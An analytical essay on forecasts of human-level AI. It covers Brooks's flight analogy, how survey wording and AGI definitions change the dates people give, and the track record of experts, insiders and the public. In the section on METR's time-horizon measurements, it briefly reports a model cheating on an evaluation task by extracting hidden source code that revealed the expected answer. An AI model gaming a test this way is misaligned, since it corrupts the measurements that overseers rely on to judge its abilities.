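Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, and the German V-2 made its first successful flight in 1942. Brooks recounts part of the V-2's history in his January scorecard, though for a different purpose. The V-2 entered service in September 1944 after more than a thousand test launches, and Germany fired 3,172 of them at targets in five countries in the last eight months of the war. The Moon landing came 27 years after the V-2's first successful flight.

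This history supports Brooks's main point, since Goddard's rocket was not an improved aeroplane. It also shows how much one technology can help another without turning into it. The aircraft makers Boeing, North American and Douglas built the three stages of the Saturn V that carried Apollo 11, and NASA grew out of a government aeronautics agency. Decades of work on aeroplanes therefore contributed to the Moon landing, contrary to a strict reading of the monkey joke.

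### What the analogy takes for granted

Brooks's comparison does show that progress can be real, measurable and useful without leading to a particular goal. In 2001 Helios, an uncrewed NASA aircraft with electric propellers, set an altitude record of about 29.5 kilometres, but the Moon is some 13,000 times further away.

Steady exponential growth doesn't guarantee a short wait either. Brooks's scorecard gives the example of quantum computers, which in 2001 split the number 15, four binary digits long, into its prime factors. By late 2024 the record was a number with 35 binary digits, so the size of the largest number had doubled 31 times in 23 years. The smallest numbers used to protect internet traffic have 1,024 binary digits. At the same rate, quantum computers would need more than 700 years to reach them (Brooks says 500). People who expect human-level AI soon extend METR's time horizons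 in the same way. But the target for quantum computers is known, whereas nobody knows whether an AI that can finish a year-long software project has reached human-level intelligence or has only improved on earlier systems.

The analogy cannot settle whether current methods will reach human-level intelligence, because it assumes an obstacle they cannot cross, as aeroplanes cannot cross the vacuum to the Moon. The Wrights' first flight covered 37 metres, and the Atlantic is about 80,000 times wider. Yet John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across it without stopping fifteen and a half years later, in 1919, using wings, propellers and petrol engines. They needed better versions of everything the Wrights had, but no new principle. Someone who thinks that current methods will scale can accept Brooks's history and still argue that human-level intelligence is more like the far side of the Atlantic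 than the Moon.

Engineers in 1903 could tell the two destinations apart. They knew that the air thins with height and how far away the Moon was, and they could use Tsiolkovsky's equation to calculate what a rocket would need. AI researchers have no accepted theory for predicting which abilities a network can acquire through more training, so "nobody knows how deep the gravity well is" applies to Brooks as much as to anyone. Human-level AI might be very far off, or the field might already have covered most of the distance.

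Analogies between AI and flight are popular, but they support different conclusions. Ford (2019), in the abstract for a talk, compares AI to artificial flight, which people first thought impossible and later very dangerous. Early inventors tried to copy birds in detail. The usual lesson is that machines needn't copy nature to match its abilities, so AI could reach human level without working as a brain does. Brooks only partly agrees. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), he points out that birds did influence the Wrights, and that designers who kept studying birds have added upturned tips to jet wings.

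The analogy also doesn't give a number of years. If 2026 corresponds to the Wrights' flight in 1903, human-level AI arrives in 2092. If it corresponds to Goddard's launch in 1926, the date is 2069, and if to the V-2's first success, 2053. If it corresponds to 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing, the date is 2034. People who think technology moves fast like to cite the same history, because a child who read about the Wrights in the newspaper could have watched the Moon landing on television 66 years later. None of these dates supports a wait of many centuries, so Brooks has to base that claim on his other arguments.

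Another difference favours a shorter wait for human-level AI. An aeroplane can't help to design a rocket, but an AI system that could never reach human level itself might still speed up the invention of one that can.

### How to tell whether AI needs a rocket

Engineers could tell if an aeroplane was approaching the limit of its method. Air density falls by about half with every five or six kilometres of height, so each further kilometre would require a larger wing or a stronger engine, until no engine was strong enough. The equivalent sign in AI would be an ability that improves less and less as developers add computing power and data, while other abilities keep improving. The clearest sign would be an ability that stays at zero throughout.

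Rising overall scores can't show whether current methods lead to human-level AI, since aeroplanes also flew higher and faster for decades without reaching the Moon. This makes the analogy hard to refute, because Brooks could call almost any success short of human-level AI a better aeroplane. For the test to be fair, critics have to name in advance something that current methods can't do.

Dreyfus did so in 1974, and the results have gone against him in one respect. Language models easily handle the book in the pen and children's stories, which were supposed to require knowledge of the whole of human life. He was right that hand-written rules would not achieve this. Neural networks did, so in a sense they were the rocket the field needed. But they still run on digital computers, so the apparent limit on machines applied only to one way of programming them.

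Mitchell's prediction has also fared poorly, at least in its strong form. She wrote that deep-learning systems often can't apply what they have learned to new situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly that ability, and the steep rise in scores on it during 2026 is hard to explain entirely by practice on similar puzzles. Models still make errors that no person would make, but they seem to be getting less brittle with further development.

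Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older knowledge of how to perceive and move supports it. If that were true of machines, a system without a body should reason badly. Yet Claude, which has no body, did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics. A defender of Moravec could answer that Claude got the missing knowledge from the writings of people who do have bodies. If so, machines can acquire it that way, and the lack of a body is less of an obstacle than Moravec thought.

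Some would attribute these gains to a new principle and call the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models a first rocket stage, while others would call it an improved propeller. This ambiguity also affects LeCun's claim that language models will not reach human level. He may be right about systems that only predict text and wrong about the products that companies sell as language models. If a company adds a world model to a language model and the combination succeeds, both sides will claim to have been right.

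The critics' predictions have been most accurate about the physical world. Brooks reports that no robot has demonstrated that it can navigate an ordinary cluttered house with steps, and that none can reliably help an old person out of bed or into the bath. The home robots in company videos move through film sets with wide, clear floors. A four-year-old can walk into a strange house and open and close a door with an unfamiliar handle. Brooks thinks machine learning alone won't give robots these skills, because they also lack suitable force sensing, materials and mechanical design.

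How much this matters depends on what "human level" means. It matters a great deal for HLMI in the ESPAI sense, which includes tasks such as bathing elderly people, and less for a standard that covers only intellectual work. Some of what Brooks describes is a lack of good robot hands rather than a lack of intelligence.

Continual learning is a better test, because it needs no body and almost every job requires it. A new employee remembers last week's mistakes and gradually gets better at the work. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage while improving elsewhere, which is the pattern we would expect if current methods, like aeroplanes, can keep improving without ever reaching the goal. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that a language model would need some added form of memory for events, and probably constant updating of the model itself, to learn this way. He added that people were working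 on both but had some way to go. If such additions soon let a model learn a job over several months as a person does, the analogy was wrong about this gap. Brooks will have much better evidence than the analogy if models keep proving theorems but still can't remember what a colleague taught them months earlier.

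## How definitions and wording change the answer

Some of the disagreement about human-level AI comes from the questions, because people with the same beliefs can give very different dates when the wording changes. The best evidence comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of the same researchers differently worded questions. Random subsets are alike on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the questions.

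### Every task or every occupation

The group asked about every task (HLMI) put the 50% date at 2047, while the group asked about every occupation (FAOL) put it at 2116, 69 years later. The gap also appeared in earlier rounds, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

The two conditions are defined in nearly the same way, so the estimates for them should be almost the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the estimates differ, but they suggest several possible explanations.

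If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, caused by the wording alone. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, interprets the gap this way and treats it as a warning about all such surveys. But respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's organisers, replied to Bouchard that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. For example, a head nurse gives injections and fills in charts, but she also decides which matters most at a given moment. Deciding is also a task, but researchers may not think of it when they read the word "task".

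Another difference is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That would make their date later, but it would explain most of the 69-year gap only if they thought a disaster was very likely.

A more promising explanation is that the FAOL respondents had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. A researcher might think machines will be able to do a typical job by 2045 but won't be able to direct a play until 2110. Directing a play is also a task, so her answer to both questions should be 2110 or later. But if nobody has prompted her to think of the hardest case, she may picture typical work and answer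 2045.

If that is what happened, 2116 reflects more careful thought than 2047. The earlier date is better known, though, and is the one Karger and colleagues give when they summarise the survey. A survey could test this explanation by asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date.

### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely gave a combined answer of 17 years, or 2040 counting from 2023. Those asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers that combined to 34 years, or 2057. Pooling the two groups' answers gives the published date of 2047. Asking about fixed dates also led to later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

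This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement was still real, because both rounds used both formats, and even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But it would be a mistake to attribute a difference between two surveys to a change of opinion if each used only one format and the formats differed.

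The 2018 survey of the US public asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed dates. In ESPAI, researchers gave later forecasts when asked this way than when asked to name a year. If the public reacts the same way, its median forecast, already early, would have been even earlier had respondents named a year. But people with no opinion tend to answer near 50%, which would have made the public's forecasts earlier. The ESPAI result doesn't show which effect was stronger, because that survey didn't include the general public.

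Bouchard gives a much more extreme example from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Respondents who gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, had a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Murphy objects that this shows how hard it is to express very small probabilities, which is a different problem from question wording. That seems right, and there is no reason to expect such a large effect on forecasts of HLMI, which most researchers give a substantial probability.

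### What each definition requires

Standards for human-level AI differ on whom the AI must outperform, how much of the work it must do better, how much it can cost, and whether physical work counts.

| Standard | What AI must do | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing's imitation game, 1950 | Pass for a person in a text conversation | Yes, since 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No, on the evidence from paid work |
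| Survey of the US public, 2018 | Do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | No, because of physical work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | GPT-5 did not (57%) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour | No |
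| ESPAI: HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| ESPAI: FAOL | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | No |

The same evidence can count against one of these standards and not against another. Claude Fable 5.2 produced professional-quality work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That is too low for LEAP's definition, which requires AI to outperform nine professionals in ten, and for the "most" work in OpenAI's charter. But it doesn't show that the model fails the 2018 standard, since the median human has never designed a building or edited a film and would probably fail nearly all of the projects. AI fails the 2018 standard because of physical work. Much of the economy still depends on people who clean, build, cook and look after others, and robots can do little of this in ordinary surroundings.

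Whether a system qualifies can also depend on its cost. A system that did all office work extremely well at twice the cost of human labour could qualify as AGI under LEAP's definition, but it would not be HLMI until it became cheaper than human workers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on its spring 2026 results describes AGI in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile standard shown in the table, while a footnote describes a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, so a forecaster who had it in mind should give a later date.

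OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. This wording once mattered to an October 2025 agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A panel of experts would have had to confirm any announcement that it had. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the companies have since replaced this condition with a fixed term. No panel therefore had to verify Greg Brockman's statement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

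### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared it with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test (a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (a machine has to do the jobs people do for a living). The society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

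The available results are uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests the use of ordinary computer programs), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not shares of human ability, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and a skilled person would not score 100% on all of them.

Huxiu attributes much of the dispute about Astra to four incompatible definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is based on economic value, and that of François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, on how efficiently a system learns something new. Google DeepMind looks for a complete profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic for AI that speeds up research. Astra looks strong by Chollet's definition, since it solved most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person and invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments.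 It looks weaker by Google DeepMind's, because it could not apply that notation to another task. On economic value, Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop run by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months.

People who use four different definitions of AGI could keep disagreeing about whether it has arrived long after a system had met three of them. Huxiu's further argument, that AGI has not arrived because nobody would dispute it if it had, is therefore unconvincing.

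The consultancy Forrester reached the opposite verdict using a definition it had published 13 months earlier. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the firm judges that Astra meets that definition, but only at the first of four stages. By that standard, a person can believe AGI is here and still expect AI to remain far below an expert for some time.

Different definitions may also explain part of the gap between forecasts. Metaculus users put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033, using a four-condition definition that 80,000 Hours considers poor. LEAP's experts named 2050 under a much stricter standard. The two groups might disagree less than the 17-year gap suggests, though they also consist of different people, and Metaculus users vary in how closely they follow AI.

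A change of definition doesn't always change the forecast. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* lists two 2022 surveys of superforecasters that defined AGI differently. One group gave a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070, or about 19% by 2050 using linear interpolation. The other gave 21% by 2050. Together with the ESPAI results, this suggests that many people answer from a general impression of how far off advanced AI is, so their answers can shift with a small change in the question but may hardly change when the definitions really differ.

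### Have critics moved the goalposts?

Many people who give early dates for human-level AI say that critics change the definition whenever AI meets it. In Scientific American, a writer quotes a friend who thinks people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence each time a machine gains an ability they thought was uniquely human. People saw chess as a sign of thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it seemed like mere calculation. Hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025.

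Critics can reply that the old tests turned out to be poor measures. Deep Blue could only play chess, though it was natural to expect more, since a person who plays like a grandmaster can also hold a conversation and learn to drive. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in the same year that the best AI agent matched a human professional on only 2.5% of freelance projects. Passing the test didn't mean that AI could do a person's work, so researchers had good reason to stop using it as a sign of human-level intelligence. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, also argues that the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI and proposes a new version.

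Replacing a test is different from changing the definition of AGI. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it has to make its benchmarks harder as AI advances. It does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for a property that is general by definition.

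This reply can become an excuse, because if critics decide after every success that the test was a bad one, no result could ever change their minds. The best protection is a standard written down in advance. ESPAI's definition of HLMI has not changed since 2016, so a researcher who adopted it then can say today that AI falls short without having changed standards. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposed ten varied tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to that list when he responded to Jensen Huang's announcement.

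Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which one could try to measure. By September 2026, the company was describing AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and a claim to have built one would be much harder to disprove.

### What "2050" means in LEAP

Even with a fixed definition, readers can misunderstand a forecast by overlooking its condition. The LEAP experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is later.

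The overall chance of arrival by a given year is 0.8 times the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50th percentile of the conditional forecast, 2050, and the 75th, 2065, so linear interpolation gives the middle of 2057. The gaps between percentiles widen over time (11 years from the 25th to the 50th, then 15 to the 75th), so a smooth curve would probably reach 62.5% a little earlier.

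This calculation would be sound for an individual forecaster, apart from the interpolation. It is only approximate for a group, because the 80% chance and the 2050 date are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, they give chances of 40%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050, though not necessarily in the same order. Multiplying the medians gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

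If the panellists who answered 60%, 80% and 95% to the first question answered 90%, 40% and 50% to the second, their overall chances are 54%, 32% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. If the first and last panellists swap their second answers, the overall chances become 30%, 32% and 85.5%, and the median falls to 32%. The published medians are the same in both cases. To get the group's true median, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers before taking the median.

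A panellist who gives less than a 50% chance of AGI before 2100 has no unconditional median date this century, but still contributes a year to the conditional median. A panellist who thinks AGI is unlikely, but would come soon if it came at all, would make the headline date earlier.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The institute corrected its own account of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. The experts expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress as the best match in 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of happening.

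Bouchard objected in November 2025 that the results left out the phrase "best match". A respondent who expects AI to stop improving still has to choose one of the three scenarios, and the slow one is the closest. The number for each scenario therefore includes people who think its description is wrong.

A reader also can't work out a probability from a predicted share. Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all will say so if it has, and almost none otherwise. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not could reasonably answer "nearly 100%", as the most likely result, or about 51%, as the average of the possible results. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which method the person used.

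The same ambiguity affects the 23%. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, so she should expect an average share of 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. Another expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance but expects the panel to be stricter, with 70% choosing the scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. He also arrives at about 23%, although he considers rapid progress three times as likely as she does.

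Murphy defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. At first he also defended presenting the answers as probabilities, as long as the report mentioned the best match. By early December the institute had corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, but the corrections can't show how many respondents had answered the simpler question about their own beliefs.

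Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario is already ambitious, which might lead respondents to treat a great deal of progress as the minimum. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Bouchard would have preferred an option with little or no progress. Murphy replied that some panellists held the opposite view and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Progress since then has also made it harder to choose a scenario. In the slow one, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics, but the household robots it describes still seem close to what might be possible by 2030.

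In a later study, Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each of three similar scenarios as the best match. Economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The public's figure was the highest, even though LEAP's public expected slower progress than experts on most specific questions. People who are unsure may divide their probability more evenly among the options they see, and an even split among three would give each 33%.

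### Disagreement under the same wording

Better wording would not bring everyone to the same answer. When LEAP's experts all estimated the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter answered 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Karger and colleagues likewise found far more disagreement within each of their groups than between the groups. Economists who answered identical questions about 2050 differed mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, which no definition of AGI could have settled.

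## Whose estimates have been accurate

Experts, company insiders, superforecasters and the public can disagree even on the same question, so it helps to compare their past accuracy. Nobody has a good record on human-level AI itself, because the only forecasts of it that have clearly come due are early ones that failed. But many narrower forecasts have come due since 2025. In these, experts and the public have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, the public usually by more. Some people who expect human-level AI soon have overestimated them.

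### Early forecasts

Many of AI's founders expected to succeed within a few decades. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, traced their predictions to the original sources and dated the height of the optimism to 1956–1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off explosive growth in science would exist within 16 years, by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 24 years, in 1994, give or take ten years.

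Some of the best-known examples are less reliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years off. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is genuine. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage. But that expectation was about how people and machines would divide the work, and Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

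Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the last group was right unless the systems of that year count as human-level.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' dates were hard to tell from laypeople's, and both resembled older predictions that had already failed. Over a third of the predicted dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do poorly, because people learn to judge well mainly when they soon find out whether they were right.

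Their result is a good reason not to trust a predicted date just because an expert gave it. It is weaker evidence about experts in general, because published predictions come from people who like to make them. In one collection that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the predictions came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Later surveys that approached people systematically found that researchers' estimates and the US public's were decades apart.

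### Forecasts of test scores

Today's forecasters get feedback much sooner, because they also predict test scores a year or a few years ahead. LEAP's experts forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the programming test on which GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the forecast was off by only about three. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, and together had solved three different ones. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated scores on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

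Experts and the public both forecast FrontierMath scores for 2030, so their estimates can be compared directly. Both medians were far below the 97.6% that GPT-6 Astra has scored on the hardest tier, and the public's was lower than the experts'. The forecasts were for a version of the test without that tier. Only the 23% of experts and 6% of the public who expected a score of at least 90% now look right.

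The forecasts of AI's time horizon at 80% success for the end of 2026 were probably too low as well. In May, Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast, and the experts' forecast was only 10% higher. The Forecasting Research Institute compared this figure with the forecasts, and it appears to be the latest firm figure on the set of tasks LEAP asked about.

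METR has struggled to measure newer models. In June, METR (2026) began to test GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) also ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. A 10% improvement on Mythos Preview since May is therefore very likely, though no published number confirms it.

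Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The AI 2027 scenario included a curve in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter noted in the thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and the best model's was still only an hour and a half in April 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach eight hours at 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jump he had thought possible.

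A few months later, a forecast erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a year-end 50% horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, Cotra thought the year-end horizon would probably exceed 100 hours. It may never be possible to score the January forecast properly. Opus 4.6's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, and according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

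### A Millennium Prize Problem

The clearest underestimate was in mathematics. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. They put theorems worthy of top mathematics journals 22 years away. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three years after the survey.

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The public gave a higher probability, which this time was closer to the truth.

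How well the proof fits these forecasts depends on how much human help each one allowed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach. LEAP's question permits a human partner if five specialists would agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The researchers in 2023 were asked about AI solving such problems itself, so someone could argue that their milestone is still ahead. But 2050 would be a good estimate only if AI took another 24 years to manage without guidance like Alpöge's. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest wording, requiring AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, and this proof probably doesn't count because of Alpöge's role.

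LEAP's 20% forecast for 2030 could even turn out to have favoured the correct outcome. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it as solved, and Clay waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. A journal would have to publish the proof by the end of 2028 for Clay to accept it in time. With the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem Clay had previously recognised as solved, seven years passed between publication and the announcement. A similar delay here would take the decision to about 2033. A respondent who gave a low probability because of these rules made a good forecast of Clay's decision, but that forecast is weak evidence of how fast they expected AI to improve.

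Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says he used this rule to set his probability for 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had to decide how far to trust the head of an AI company, and he gave the statement a lot of weight. Hassabis was off by only a few months, though the solutions in autumn 2026 came from OpenAI's model and Claude. His remark was therefore a better guide than either panel's median, but he had said only that a solution might be that close, and one success doesn't establish a track record.

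The researchers in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be capable of installing the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040, ten years before it could solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Robots still can't get around an ordinary cluttered house. Mayland had warned himself that this could happen, since tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. If experts misjudge which abilities will come first, their date for the last ability deserves less confidence than their knowledge of the field would suggest.

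### Forecasts for 2025

The largest set of scored predictions comes from the survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of its 421 participants, most of whom had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Of the participants, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

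| Question | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
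| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The participants predicted the benchmark scores well, with one large miss on Cybench. But two thirds of them answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. They therefore had a much smaller rise left to predict than the table suggests.

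Survey participants predicted barely half of the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as the starting point. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, and revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The participants expected AI to change the world within a few years, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also predicted a much larger rise in public concern than occurred.

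Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people who expect early dates still forecast well. Three people at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the organisers' ranking.

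### The public's date of 2026

In 2018, the US public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI still doesn't meet that standard because of the physical tasks it includes.

AI is closer to human level at office work, but it has gaps there too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. But Epoch's employees are a much tougher comparison than the median human. If the 2018 question had left out physical work, the public's date might look quite accurate.

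A 50% forecast also allows for a miss, so the fact that the public's date passed without human-level AI does not show that the researchers' estimate of 2061, from the 2016 survey, is more accurate. If machines reach human level before the middle of 2043, the public's date will have been closer. That would not prove that laypeople understood the technology better, because the researchers had a stricter definition in mind.

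### Reasons to discount each group

Company insiders have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a belief that human-level AI is near helps to sell chips, shares and subscriptions. They also chose to work at these companies. The usual reply is that insiders know things outsiders don't, as in Hassabis's remark about the prize problems. Motives are also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Some participants in the 2025 survey lowered their forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since strong hacking abilities would bring more scrutiny. This made their forecasts less accurate.

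Critics accuse people on every side of bad motives. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some executives who warn about AI want regulation to protect them from competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace enthusiasm for AI to a political ideology. These charges would apply whether human-level AI was near or far off, so checking insiders' predictions with specific dates is better than guessing at their motives.

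Academic researchers may have the opposite incentive, because predicting human-level AI too early makes them look foolish and few people notice a prediction that proves too late. The field had a bad experience with its founders' promises, and historians cited by Muehlhauser describe older researchers in the 1980s warning younger ones against claiming too much. However, this can't be the main reason the forecasts from LEAP's experts were too low, because the superforecasters gave nearly the same answers and have no reputation in AI research to protect. Murphy and colleagues also offer prizes for accuracy, which should reward a panellist for giving an unfashionable number that turns out to be right.

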